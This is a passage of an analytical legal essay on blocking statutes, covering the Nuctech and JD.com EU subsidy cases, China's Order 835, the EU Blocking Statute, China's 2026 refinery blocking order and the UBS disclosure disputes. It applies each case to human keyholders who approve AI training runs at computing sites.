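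The law firm A&O Shearman infers from the 2024 order, in *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*, that Nuctech could have resisted the demand only if it had asked the Chinese authorities for an exemption and they had refused. Asking first is sensible, but the firm's reading may overstate how useful a refusal from Beijing would be. The president held Nuctech's failure to ask against it, but there is no statement in the order that asking would have been enough, and the passage on the rules of third states suggests that it would not.

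### The question still before the General Court

The General Court heard the subsidiaries' main action, which asks it to annul the inspection decision, on 14 April 2026. It sat with more judges than usual, a sign that it considered the case important. By then the dispute concerned 21 mailboxes. VBB says the company had archived them in China before it came under any suspicion, which would answer the charge that it moved its data to escape investigators.

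The judges must decide whether emails on a parent company's server are "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", the regulation's limit on what inspectors may examine, and whether the demand was compatible with international law. Simmons & Simmons reported on 15 June 2026 that the court had not ruled, and no judgment seems to have followed by early December. The firm expects the ruling to influence other fields where the Commission has similar powers, including competition and AI law.

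A test based on access, which resembles the broader version of the American control test, would matter a good deal to keyholders. If a technician in Warsaw can use a key stored in Beijing, an EU inspector could argue that the key is accessible in Warsaw. A key inside a device that only someone in Beijing can operate would be much less accessible to the subsidiary. An operator who wants keyholders in different countries to be independent has to enforce that independence through technical permissions, because assigning the key to China on a company chart will not help if staff in Poland can use it.

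### Order 835

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order 835, a regulation to counter what it considers improper uses of power by foreign states outside their own territory. *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) dates the regulation's entry into force to 7 April, though accounts differ on the exact day. The regulation ranks below a statute but above the blocking rules that the commerce ministry adopted in 2021.

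Under Order 835, the Justice Ministry can issue a public notice declaring a foreign measure improper. According to Mei, it takes into account:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations;
- whether the foreign state has an inadequate connection to the matter;
- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the lawful rights of Chinese citizens and organisations;
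- any other factors that the ministry ought to consider.

These criteria would fit almost any foreign order that the Chinese government disliked. Harm to a single Chinese company's rights may satisfy the third, and the last is a catch-all.

Once the ministry has issued a notice and banned compliance, nobody may carry out the measure or help carry it out. An affected company can apply to the ministry for an exemption. Anyone who breaks the ban risks fines and restrictions on doing business with Chinese companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026) also lists limits on public procurement, on sending data abroad and on entering or leaving China. The government can also put foreign organisations and individuals that promote or take part in an improper measure on a list of malicious entities, freeze their assets and bar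 them from the country.

Chinese companies and citizens can also sue for damages in a Chinese court if someone else's compliance with the foreign measure causes them a loss. For example, if a Chinese bank gave the Commission its loan files on a customer, and the Commission used them to order the customer to repay a subsidy, the customer could sue the bank. The bank would therefore risk a large private claim even if officials ignored the disclosure.

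Order 835 reaches further than Article 36. Article 36 binds people inside China, whereas a notice under Order 835 can bind any organisation or individual. The ministry can also ban compliance with any kind of foreign measure, including one unrelated to data. If A ordered a keyholder in Shanghai to approve a training run, the ministry could declare that order improper and forbid the approval. The regulation forbids nothing until the ministry issues a notice, just as the 1980 act requires a British minister to act first.

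A ban this broad can itself become a form of foreign pressure. In the earlier example, a site has five keyholders, three of whom must approve a run. Two live in A, one in B and two elsewhere. If A orders all five to approve, and B bans compliance by anyone anywhere, the two keyholders outside both countries may obey B because they have customers there. With the keyholder in B, that would make three refusals, enough for B to stop the run even though only one keyholder lives there. Keyholders without assets or business in B could ignore the ban. Mei similarly calls enforcement of Order 835 against European entities with no assets in China largely symbolic.

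### The notice on Nuctech

China has separately ordered companies not to comply with certain American sanctions, but the Justice Ministry aimed its first two notices under Order 835 at European subsidy investigations. It issued the first on 15 May 2026, a month after the Nuctech hearing, with immediate effect. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), a newsletter article broadly sympathetic to the Chinese position, translates the announcement in full. The notice calls the EU's "cross-border investigative actions against Chinese entities" in the Nuctech case improper and forbids any organisation or individual to implement or assist them.

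The ministry said that the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. The next day, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) gave a further reason, accusing the EU of forcing Chinese banks to cooperate as well by demanding extensive access to information in China that had nothing to do with the investigation. The notice therefore protects records about Nuctech held by other companies, as well as the mailboxes that Nuctech had refused to produce.

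The notice is less clear about how much cooperation it forbids. Mei reads it as declaring the EU's investigation improper from the start. The text is narrower, because it refers to cross-border actions against Chinese entities, and Geopolitechs takes it to cover only requests for data inside China. On that reading, Nuctech's Warsaw office can still answer questions about its European contracts from files kept in Warsaw. The narrower reading seems better, but the notice does not specify whether a Polish subsidiary counts as a Chinese entity or whether opening a Beijing mailbox from Warsaw counts as cross-border. A cautious company would ask the ministry to decide.

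Outside lawyers and technicians face the same uncertainty. A law firm that translates a Chinese document for the Commission, or an IT contractor who copies a server, may be assisting a banned measure. Geopolitechs says China could use Order 835 against third parties who help EU investigators, including multinational law firms, accountants and IT providers. Even if Nuctech decided to accept the Chinese penalties itself, it might find it hard to comply with the Commission because its advisers could no longer safely help.

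The Chinese government wants foreign investigators who need data from China to ask the state rather than the company. France took much the same position over OVHcloud, but it also offered to deliver the data by treaty within weeks. Mei notes that the EU and China have no judicial assistance treaty designed for data. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission carry out inspections outside the EU if the other country cooperates. China would probably not agree to an inspection aimed at its subsidies, since its government would be helping to build a case against its own industrial policy.

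### When the investigator assumes the worst

The Commission can often proceed without the missing documents. If a company does not cooperate, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation allows the Commission to decide on "the facts available", and the result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated fully.

Geopolitechs reports that the Commission used the same technique in earlier trade cases, under separate rules on subsidized imports. In an investigation of Chinese coated paper around 2010, banks withheld loan assessments and approval records because of Chinese confidentiality rules. The Commission replaced the missing figures with much higher interest rates from elsewhere, including rates for lower-rated companies in Taiwan. It concluded that the paper makers had received cheap loans, which it treated as subsidies. The companies challenged the decision in court and lost.

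Similar arguments failed over solar panels between 2012 and 2017, and over rolled steel in 2017, when the Commission said it could not verify that state banks had lent on market terms and so treated the loans as subsidies. Chinese banks and an export insurer again withheld credit files in cases about glass fibre fabrics, and in 2023 the General Court again upheld the Commission. Geopolitechs concludes that EU practice is arguably harsher than that of American courts, whose judges at least sometimes discuss comity. The comparison is fair but limited, because American judges also usually order disclosure.

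This technique shifts the cost of a blocking statute to the exporter, which pays a higher duty because the Chinese state withholds bank files that the exporter never controlled. An investigator who can assume the worst about those files also has less reason to negotiate with the state for access.

Keyholders would be only partly exposed to this kind of adverse inference. If an AI regulator in country A demanded the logs of a training run and country B forbade their release, the regulator could assume that the run had been dangerous and punish the developer, so withholding the logs might deny A very little. But the machines will not start without the actual key or approval, so a keyholder who refuses to provide it denies A what it wants.

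### JD.com and the purchase of Ceconomy

The second notice concerned JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer that had offered €2.2 billion for Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics shops. In May 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary concerns that Chinese subsidies to JD.com could distort the EU market (*Commission opens in-depth foreign subsidies investigation into JD.com's proposed acquisition of CECONOMY*). It set out its formal objections on 22 July, according to Reuters' *EU regulator sends charge sheet to JD.com over Ceconomy deal*.

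The Justice Ministry responded on 19 August, again accusing the EU of demanding "extensive and unnecessary" information from within China, according to Reuters' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe*. This time it described the target only as a Chinese entity. The next day, a commerce ministry spokesman said that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the case, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026).

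Meanwhile, JD.com had offered concessions on how it would behave in Europe after the purchase. Reuters' *Chinese e-commerce giant JD.com offers EU remedies in Ceconomy takeover probe* reported the offer on 20 August, citing an EU filing. In September, Reuters' *JD.com's Ceconomy concessions face criticism* cited a source who said that Ceconomy would pay market rates for JD.com's logistics and technology, and that smaller rivals could use them on fair terms. Rivals were not satisfied, and the Commission passed their criticism on to JD.com. The Commission's deadline for a decision was at that point 23 October.

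The decision came on 3 November, and the Commission approved the purchase with conditions. It had found that JD.com received preferential financing, tax incentives and grants from China that were liable to distort the EU market, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). China Daily's *EU approves JD takeover of Germany's Ceconomy* (2026) gives the conditions:

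- JD.com must offer other retailers warehousing, logistics and technology services on the same terms as Ceconomy.
- Ceconomy and JD.com must deal with each other at market rates, including when one lends to the other.
- An independent trustee will check compliance for ten years.

The Commission approved the deal less than three months after the Chinese notice, but the evidence does not support the conclusion that the notice led to the approval. JD.com's offer became public a day after the notice, and a company does not normally put together such a package in a day. Approval with commitments is also an ordinary outcome. Wolters Kluwer describes two earlier takeovers by companies from the United Arab Emirates, e& and ADNOC, which both went through after in-depth subsidy investigations in which the buyers cooperated and offered commitments, and neither case involved a Chinese notice.

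There is also no good evidence that the notice harmed JD.com. The Commission found that the company had received preferential financing, but it is unclear whether it based this on bank files, which would have shown whether the loans were cheaper than market loans, or on assumptions. Liu (2026), in *EU's approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the deal was the first Chinese acquisition that the Commission approved after an in-depth investigation under the EU's foreign subsidies law.

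The case shows that a company banned from helping an investigation can continue dealing with the investigator. The notice covered cross-border demands for information, and JD.com could still promise to treat rival retailers fairly in Germany. JD.com kept control of its commercial decisions, while the Chinese government decided whether the banks' records could leave China.

### Did the notice help Nuctech or decide for it?

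Geopolitechs argues that the notice strengthened Nuctech's refusal. Before May 2026, the company had to persuade European judges that Chinese law forbade disclosure, and they found its account insufficient. It can now show an official document in which the Chinese government forbids compliance with this particular demand.

The notice fills some of the gaps that the General Court's president identified. The president had doubted that Chinese law bound companies in Poland and the Netherlands, but the notice applies to any organisation. Nuctech had also not shown that the Chinese authorities would withhold approval, but after the Justice Ministry's announcement they seem very unlikely to grant it.

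But the notice probably came too late to affect the pending case. According to the president's order, judges assess the legality of an inspection decision on the facts known when the Commission adopted it. The Commission adopted this one in April 2024, so a ban from May 2026 can hardly make it unlawful. The ban might help Nuctech more if the Commission fined the company for continuing to refuse, because Nuctech could then argue that it had no real choice. Mei doubts that this argument would work, because EU law has no equivalent of the American defence of foreign state compulsion. The only general statement from the EU courts so far, in the president's order, is also unfavourable to Nuctech.

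Nuctech's earlier conduct is further evidence that the notice took the decision away from the company. Reuters' *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection* (2025) reports that Nuctech accepted its defeat in March 2025 "with disappointment but respect". A Wolters Kluwer post describes the company as conciliatory and willing to cooperate when the Commission opened its in-depth investigation that December, while the Chinese Chamber of Commerce remained highly critical. The post suggested that Chinese companies might start cooperating to get through investigations faster while their government kept up the political pressure. Five months after the investigation opened, the Justice Ministry banned any such cooperation involving data in China.

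Public statements are weak evidence of what a company wants, and Nuctech was still fighting in court. It may have asked for the notice privately, or welcomed it. But its interests can easily diverge from the government's. Nuctech sells scanners in Europe and has an obvious interest in a mild decision, while the Chinese government also has to think about future investigations. Geopolitechs argues that the notice helps the company, but also says that Beijing would apparently rather see Nuctech heavily penalised or driven out of Europe than let a foreign government obtain the company's internal data directly.

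Before the notice, Nuctech's parent company already needed official approval to release the mailboxes if Article 36 covered them. But it could decide whether to apply, argue that some emails fell outside the law, or quietly let its Warsaw staff open the mailboxes and accept a small risk of punishment. After the notice, it could only apply for an exemption from the ministry that had just declared the demand an attack on China's sovereignty.

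On balance, the notice seems to have given more power to the Chinese government than to Nuctech. A company that had already decided never to disclose would lose little and gain a better excuse. But if the company was undecided, the government has made the decision for it, and the company still pays the European penalties.

A ban on compliance would also make it harder for a keyholder to approve safe runs, which is part of the job. Suppose A orders a keyholder in China to approve a training run, the Justice Ministry bans compliance, and the keyholder then examines the run and concludes that it is safe. Approving it would look exactly like obeying A, so the keyholder would have to refuse or ask the ministry for permission to act on their own judgment.

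## Laws that forbid obeying foreign sanctions

The European Commission wanted Nuctech's records. A state that imposes economic sanctions instead tells companies to stop serving a customer and threatens those that continue. When it threatens foreign companies over business that has no other link to it, lawyers call the measures secondary sanctions. A keyholder would receive a very similar order if a state wanted a computing site to shut out a particular laboratory. The EU and China both forbid their companies to obey certain American sanctions, yet some of their largest companies and banks have stopped serving the sanctioned customers.

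### The EU Blocking Statute

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), usually called the EU Blocking Statute, was the EU's response to new American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. An annex lists the foreign laws it covers, which are all American and now all concern Cuba or Iran. Article 5 forbids compliance with "any requirement or prohibition, including requests of foreign courts" that rests on a listed law. The ban covers both direct compliance and compliance through a subsidiary, whether "actively or by deliberate omission". Deliberate omission matters for keyholders because they can exclude a user by not answering the user's request.

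The Commission can authorise a company to comply with a listed law, fully or partly, if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. A committee of member states votes on each draft authorisation. Anyone bound by the statute who loses money because of a listed law can recover it from whoever caused the loss, and courts can seize and sell that party's assets in the EU. Companies must tell the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests.

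Member states set the penalties for breaking the ban, which must be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000.

The statute binds companies incorporated in the EU and everyone who lives there, except foreign residents while they are in their own country. An American keyholder who lives in Munich could therefore obey an American order during a visit home, much as a foreign national can escape the British act by leaving the country.

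A keyholder has no protection against an American law that is not listed in the annex. The Commission can add it, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have two months to object. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and announced that American sanctions would return. The Commission adopted a longer annex on 6 June, and it took effect on 7 August. That was soon enough for trade contracts, but an order to stop a training run could achieve its purpose in a day.

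### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, runs the network they use to send each other payment instructions. In 2012 the EU itself banned this service for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement took effect. On 5 November 2018, when the last of the American sanctions returned, SWIFT announced that it would suspend some Iranian banks again.

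SWIFT called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. It did not say it was obeying American law, which the EU had just forbidden it to do. But the US treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had warned days earlier that SWIFT could face sanctions itself if it kept serving the banks on the American list.

The new annex closely described SWIFT's position without naming it. It included a 2012 American law against providing "specialized financial messaging services" to Iran's central bank and certain other Iranian banks. It also listed the possible penalties for breaking that law, including the loss of loans and transfers through American banks, limits on accounts there, and a ban on dealing in property under American jurisdiction. SWIFT connects most of the world's dollar banks and could hardly operate under such restrictions.

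Belgium could have penalised SWIFT, and European companies that lost Iranian business could have sued it. Neither threat was very credible. There is no public record of Belgium punishing SWIFT, and a penalty large enough to change its decision would have endangered a network that European banks needed as much as other banks did. A country that hosts a large AI computing site might hesitate in the same way if the site depended on American chips.

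American officials also needed to persuade only one company. In the earlier example of a site with five keyholders, A already has two of the three refusals it needs to keep a user out. The keyholder in B would face much the same choice as SWIFT.

### When a company must explain itself

The EU Court of Justice first interpreted the statute in a dispute between Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank, and Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. The bank's German branch relied on Telekom for its phone and internet lines. In 2018, after the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list, Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank early, without giving reasons or asking the Commission for authorisation. About half of the Deutsche Telekom group's turnover came from the United States.

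*The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) summarises the case. A German court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open for the normal notice period but held that it could then end the contracts in the ordinary way. The bank appealed, and the appeal court in Hamburg asked the Court of Justice what Article 5 required.

The judges held that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. Otherwise companies could obey the sanctions out of fear, and the statute would achieve little.

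They also ruled that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason. But if the customer sues, and the evidence suggests on its face that the company was obeying a listed American law, the company must prove that it had a different reason. German law would normally have left the whole burden of proof on the bank, which had no access to Telekom's internal files.

Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the Court on the case, had wanted companies to justify such terminations from the start, because otherwise they could obey American law without saying so. The Court's compromise still makes it risky for a keyholder to give no reason. Suppose A's sanctions law is in the annex, and a keyholder in Hamburg has admitted a laboratory every month for a year but stops the week after A sanctions it. A German judge could well ask the keyholder to prove they had another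 reason. Safety objections that the keyholder wrote down before A's order would help, but a keyholder who honestly changed their mind that week might lose.

The remedy works better for contracts than for approvals. Under German law, a termination that breaks a statutory ban is void, so a court can treat the phone contract as still in force. To undo a refused approval, the court would have to order the keyholder to approve, which would replace the keyholder's judgment with the court's.

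### The proportionality limit

The judges then limited the statute's effect because EU law also protects the freedom to conduct a business. A court may keep the contract in force only if this does not cause the company disproportionate loss. The judge must weigh the aims of the statute against how likely the company is to lose money in the United States, and how much. The judge must also consider Telekom's apparent failure to ask the Commission for authorisation.

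Hogan would have let only the Commission grant this relief. The Court let national judges consider it too, so the outcome depends less on a political body. A keyholder with good reason to obey A can argue the point before an independent judge, even without the Commission's permission.

But the limit also weakens the protection when a keyholder needs it most. A larger American threat means a larger likely loss, which gives the keyholder a better excuse for complying. If A can threaten to ruin a company, there is a fair chance that European law will excuse the company for obeying. A keyholder with little business in A has a much weaker excuse.

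### China's order of 2 May 2026

China has a similar law, the Blocking Rules, which its commerce ministry adopted in January 2021 and first used in May 2026, in a dispute over Iranian oil. On 24 April 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian) Refinery, one of China's largest private refiners, accusing it of buying crude from Iran's armed forces. The Treasury had already sanctioned four smaller refineries since March 2025. On 2 May the ministry barred anyone bound by the rules from recognising, enforcing or complying with the sanctions on these five companies.

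Lawyers disagree about whom the order binds. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) says it binds Chinese citizens, Chinese companies and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, but not foreign citizens in China. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) includes them. The narrower reading seems better, because Reed Smith (2026) summarises the order as addressing Chinese citizens, legal persons and organisations. An American keyholder living in Shanghai would probably be free to obey an American order, but the local company employing them would not. Order 835, by contrast, can bind people anywhere.

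| | EU Blocking Statute | China's 2021 Blocking Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign measures covered | American laws listed in the annex | Whatever the commerce ministry names in an order |
| Who can permit compliance | The Commission, after a committee vote | The commerce ministry |
| Penalty for complying | Set by each member state | Warnings, correction orders and fines with no stated amount |
| Private claims | Against whoever caused the loss | Against anyone whose compliance caused the loss, including foreigners |

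A Chinese company that wants an exemption must give the ministry its reasons, and the ministry has 30 days to decide, or less in an urgent case. Fortune's *China’s unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) mentions exceptional hardship or inconvenience as possible grounds. Caixin's *Inside China’s Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026) describes the criteria as opaque, so a bank could not easily predict the ministry's decision.

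### What the banks and traders did

The refiners depend on banks. Hengli's listed parent expected to arrange total credit of 235 billion yuan, about $34 billion, in 2026. On 28 April, before the Chinese order, the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) warned banks about these refineries in *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026). ("Teapot" is the trade's name for an independent refinery.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had also written to two Chinese banks. After the order, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that anyone who complied with it, including foreign banks, would risk secondary sanctions.

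China's own bank regulator had advised the country's largest banks to suspend new loans to the five refiners and await further guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The Edge Singapore's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* adds that the regulator advised them verbally, before the public holiday that began on 1 May, and told them not to call in existing loans. The commerce ministry published its order on 2 May. The advice apparently still stood when the story appeared on 7 May.

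The report relies on anonymous sources, and the regulator did not comment, but its account is consistent with how Chinese companies and banks have responded to American sanctions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that China's major companies and banks still complied with them because of their exposure to the American-dominated financial system. State banks had earlier followed sanctions on Iran, North Korea and even senior officials in Hong Kong.

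Keyholders find such verbal advice harder to deal with than a formal exemption. The public order requires them to ignore A's sanctions, but another agency phones to advise caution. If they follow that advice and a customer sues, they may have no document to show the court. The government benefits, however, because it can condemn A's sanctions in public and still protect its banks.

Refiners, traders and port officials told S&P Global that they expected a financial clampdown from Washington despite the order. Companies did not have to choose immediately between obeying the order and obeying the sanctions, because OFAC's *General License V* gave them until 24 May to wind down their dealings with Hengli. Banks could also use yuan, which makes payments less visible to American officials.

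### What became of the sanctions

For a time, it seemed the two governments might settle the matter. On 15 May, after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, President Trump said he would decide within days whether to ease sanctions on Chinese companies that buy Iranian oil, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He May Remove Some Iran-Linked Sanctions on China* (2026). In June, during talks with Iran, the US Treasury issued a 60-day waiver for the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil, according to Beijing Bulletin's *US lifts sanctions on Iranian oil*.

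The waiver would have run out around 21 August. Late that month the Treasury announced a new campaign to cut Iran off from the world economy (*Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*). The campaign extended the threat of secondary sanctions to foreigners working in five more sectors of the Iranian economy, including technology and shipping. On 20 November the Treasury sanctioned another group of oil intermediaries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury targets Iranian oil intermediaries with sanctions* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Treasury had taken the five refineries off its list.

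Hengli seems to have kept buying Iranian oil. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil* still described it as a leading importer, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Chinese order probably explains little of this, because private refiners depend less on dollars than the large state-owned ones and had bought discounted Iranian oil for years before China told them to ignore the sanctions. The order may have mattered more as a bargaining move, since it came less than two weeks before the two presidents met and discussed the sanctions.

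### The Singaporean carrier and other private suits

Chinese companies can also enforce anti-sanctions law in court, without waiting for a ministry to impose a fine. A Singaporean carrier lost a case in the Shanghai Maritime Court after it refused to deliver goods worth just over 4.99 million yuan (about $730,000) and shipped them back to Shanghai because the Chinese sender was under foreign sanctions. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) identifies the plaintiff as a Hong Kong company. Singaporean law governed the contract, but the judges held that China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law still applied and that foreign sanctions did not excuse the carrier. They ordered it to compensate the plaintiff. China's highest court published the ruling as a typical case on 24 June 2026, which should encourage other judges to follow it.

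The ruling rests on a different law from the refinery order and did not require a prior ministry order. A keyholder abroad who refused a Chinese customer because of A's sanctions could face a similar claim, and a contract clause choosing another country's law might not protect the keyholder.

The customer still has to collect the money, which is easiest against a business that sends valuable property to China. Caixin describes a 2024 suit in which a Chinese marine engineering firm had a foreign ship detained and won a settlement of about 86 million yuan within 39 days.

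Local subsidiaries are just as exposed. *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two suits by Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company. In 2023 Haiyue tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong company through two American banks, but they never completed the transfers. The United States later sanctioned the Hong Kong company, and the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to American officials. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the money plus interest, even though the decisions about the money were made in the United States. Both cases were pending when the firm wrote.

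### Must the penalty exceed the cost of defying A?

A blocking statute may work only when the keyholder's expected penalty at home, *p*(B) × *F*(B), exceeds its expected penalty in A, *p*(A) × *F*(A). SWIFT and the large Chinese banks fit this well. Telekom fits too, if it ended the contracts for the reason the timing suggests. It risked at most €500,000 in fines at home, while half its group's turnover was in the United States.

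Several cases count against the claim. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. British ministers used the 1980 act to forbid several companies to obey the American controls, and the engineering firm John Brown shipped its turbines despite American retaliation. The United States lifted the controls that November. The fine for disobeying a British minister was almost certainly not John Brown's main reason for shipping, because the company had a valuable contract that it wanted to fulfil.

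The EU statute also had some early success without large penalties. In the late 1990s the EU and the United States agreed to hold back most of the disputed sanctions on European companies, and American presidents suspended the lawsuits under the Libertad Act until 2019. The EU had also complained to the World Trade Organization, so it is hard to know how much the statute contributed. But in both this dispute and the pipeline case, allied governments acted together, which made it unattractive for A to keep punishing their companies. A statute can therefore help by lowering *p*(A), even if *F*(B) is small.

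A court order may do the same for a single company. Telekom had to serve Bank Melli through the notice period, and there is no public sign that the United States punished it for doing so. An American official might reasonably treat a company that obeys a judge more leniently than one that chooses to keep a sanctioned customer.

The claim also leaves out what the keyholder wants. If *v* is the value they place on refusing, they will refuse when *v* + *p*(B) × *F*(B) is greater than *p*(A) × *F*(A). For the private refiners, *v* was the profit on cheap oil, which was enough even without Chinese law. A keyholder who believes that a training run would be dangerous may also have a high *v*, so even a modest penalty at home could be enough to make them refuse.

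A large penalty does not guarantee refusal either. The Chinese rules state no maximum fine, but a bank that follows its own regulator's advice has little reason to expect a fine, so *p*(B) is close to zero whatever the size of *F*(B). European governments could raise their fines, but a company facing ruin in the United States could then argue that the European fine was disproportionate.

For some keyholders *v* is negative. Suppose A orders a site to shut out a user whom the keyholder in B already considers dangerous. B's penalty for complying pushes the keyholder to admit the user against their own judgment. Under the Bank Melli rule, they could still shut the user out if they could prove that they did so because of the danger and not because of A's order.

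## Refusals settled between governments: Swiss banks, payment data and Chinese audit papers

A government that backs a keyholder's refusal can also give it up in negotiations. The United States has reached agreements with Switzerland over the clients of a Swiss bank, with the EU over records of international payments, and with China over the working papers of Chinese auditors. In each dispute, a private organisation held information that American officials wanted, and governments eventually decided how much of it the officials would get. The blocks still delayed the transfers, in one case by more than a decade, and sometimes made them smaller.

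### What Swiss law forbids

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, from which Zurich sought a waiver in 2019, covers anyone who carries out or helps with an unauthorised official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil. The translation in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* gives the penalty as up to three years in prison or a fine, and at least a year in prison in serious cases.

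Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance on the boundaries* traces the ban to a 1935 law against foreign spies, which parliament passed after German agents abducted an exiled journalist from Basel. The ban applies to evidence because Swiss law treats gathering it as a judge's work. An employee who collects files in Zurich because an Ohio court demanded them is doing that work for a foreign court. Reeves, Schneider and Vasella (2025) explain in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the foreign order is no defence.

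Article 273 forbids making a Swiss manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign government or company. Swiss authorities relied partly on it when they confiscated bank records in the Interhandel case. The owner of a secret can usually consent to its release, but not if Switzerland has its own interest in keeping it secret. Bank secrecy comes from a separate law, the Banking Act of 1934, which makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal a client's affairs without the client's consent.

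A key to a Swiss computing site could well be a trade secret, so Article 273 is a better ground than privacy law for refusing to hand it over. An order to approve a training run is harder to refuse under either Article 273 or Article 271, because approving a run discloses no secret and is not normally an official's job.

Under Article 271, whether cooperating with American investigators was a crime depended largely on whether the Swiss government had agreed to it. Swiss prosecutors have used the article against people who cooperated, and on 1 November 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who was fined only 10,000 francs for giving client files directly to the US Justice Department. Yet in 2013 the government had offered banks permits under the same article so that they could join a Justice Department programme, although the permits did not let them name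 clients.

### One bank and two opposite orders

By 2008 American prosecutors had evidence that UBS, Switzerland's biggest bank, had helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities, and threatened to indict the bank. On 18 February 2009 FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered UBS to give the prosecutors the files of 255 clients. FINMA's *UBS client data* (2011) explains that criminal charges would have seriously endangered the bank's liquidity, and so its existence. UBS also admitted wrongdoing by some of its employees and agreed to pay $780 million, according to Swissinfo's *Authority says UBS data handover was “correct”*.

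Until that day, an employee who gave those names to the Justice Department would have committed a crime, but the regulator's order made the disclosure compulsory.

The American tax authorities then asked a federal court in Miami to make UBS identify the holders of about 52,000 accounts. This time the Swiss government opposed disclosure. It told the court that Swiss law forbade UBS to comply and that the government would take all necessary measures to stop it. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice wrote in *Swiss Law Prohibits Handing Over Client Information* that UBS would "by no means be in a position to comply". This went further than a threat of punishment, because UBS could not choose to hand over the names and accept the Swiss penalty.

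The two governments settled in August 2009. The United States would send Switzerland a tax treaty request covering about 4,450 accounts and later drop the Miami case. Swiss tax officials would examine each account, and its holder could appeal to a Swiss court.

UBS therefore spent 2009 doing whatever the Swiss government required, first disclosing and then withholding. It had no real opportunity to act on its own view of its clients' privacy. The bank's size explains much of this. The United States threatened only one company, but the collapse of UBS would have damaged the whole Swiss economy, so the government had its own reasons to give in. A home state would find it easier to stand by a keyholder whose ruin would do little harm to its economy, such as a retired engineer or a small firm.

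### The clients win in court, then lose

UBS and the regulator had already announced the first transfer when a Swiss court issued an injunction against it. The main ruling came on 5 January 2010, when the Federal Administrative Court found the regulator's order unlawful. The court recognised that the regulator was in a difficult position, but held that it should have asked the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, for approval (FINMA's *Comment on the Federal Administrative Court ruling* (2010)). The regulator had relied on powers meant for banks close to insolvency, and the court did not think those powers covered client data. According to International Business Times' *Order UBS release client data ruled unlawful*, the court thought the files should have gone through official assistance.

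The regulator appealed, partly to find out how much freedom it had in a crisis. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled in its favour on 15 July 2011, as the court announced in *Disclosure of UBS customer data by FINMA* (2011). Business Recorder's *Swiss court says was right to give US bank data* quotes the judges' view that an indictment would have bankrupted UBS, with "virtually uncontrollable economic repercussions for Switzerland". The judges accepted that the Banking Act did not authorise the order, but relied on the state's general power to avert a grave danger.

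That reasoning should worry anyone who relies on a Swiss ban, because a large enough threat from the demanding state can create the emergency that justifies lifting it. Breaching bank secrecy had been a crime for 75 years, and the law contained no exception for American threats, but the judges found one in the executive's unwritten powers.

Burroughes (2010), in *Unlawful For Regulator To Make UBS Divulge Client Accounts Last Feb*, thought the first ruling might also disrupt the wider agreement. Two weeks later the same court did disrupt it, holding in another case that the tax treaty covered fraud but not a mere failure to declare an account. Most of the 4,450 accounts involved only a failure to declare. The two governments rewrote the agreement as a treaty in March 2010, the Swiss parliament approved it in June, and the court accepted it in July.

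Independent judges thus protected the clients for about half a year, until the government and parliament changed the law. The 255 clients in the first group gained even less from winning in court, because the Justice Department already had their files. A keyholder who surrenders a key under an order later ruled unlawful is slightly better off, because the operator can replace the key. But if the demanding state has already used the key to copy model weights or complete a training run, winning in court later cannot undo that.

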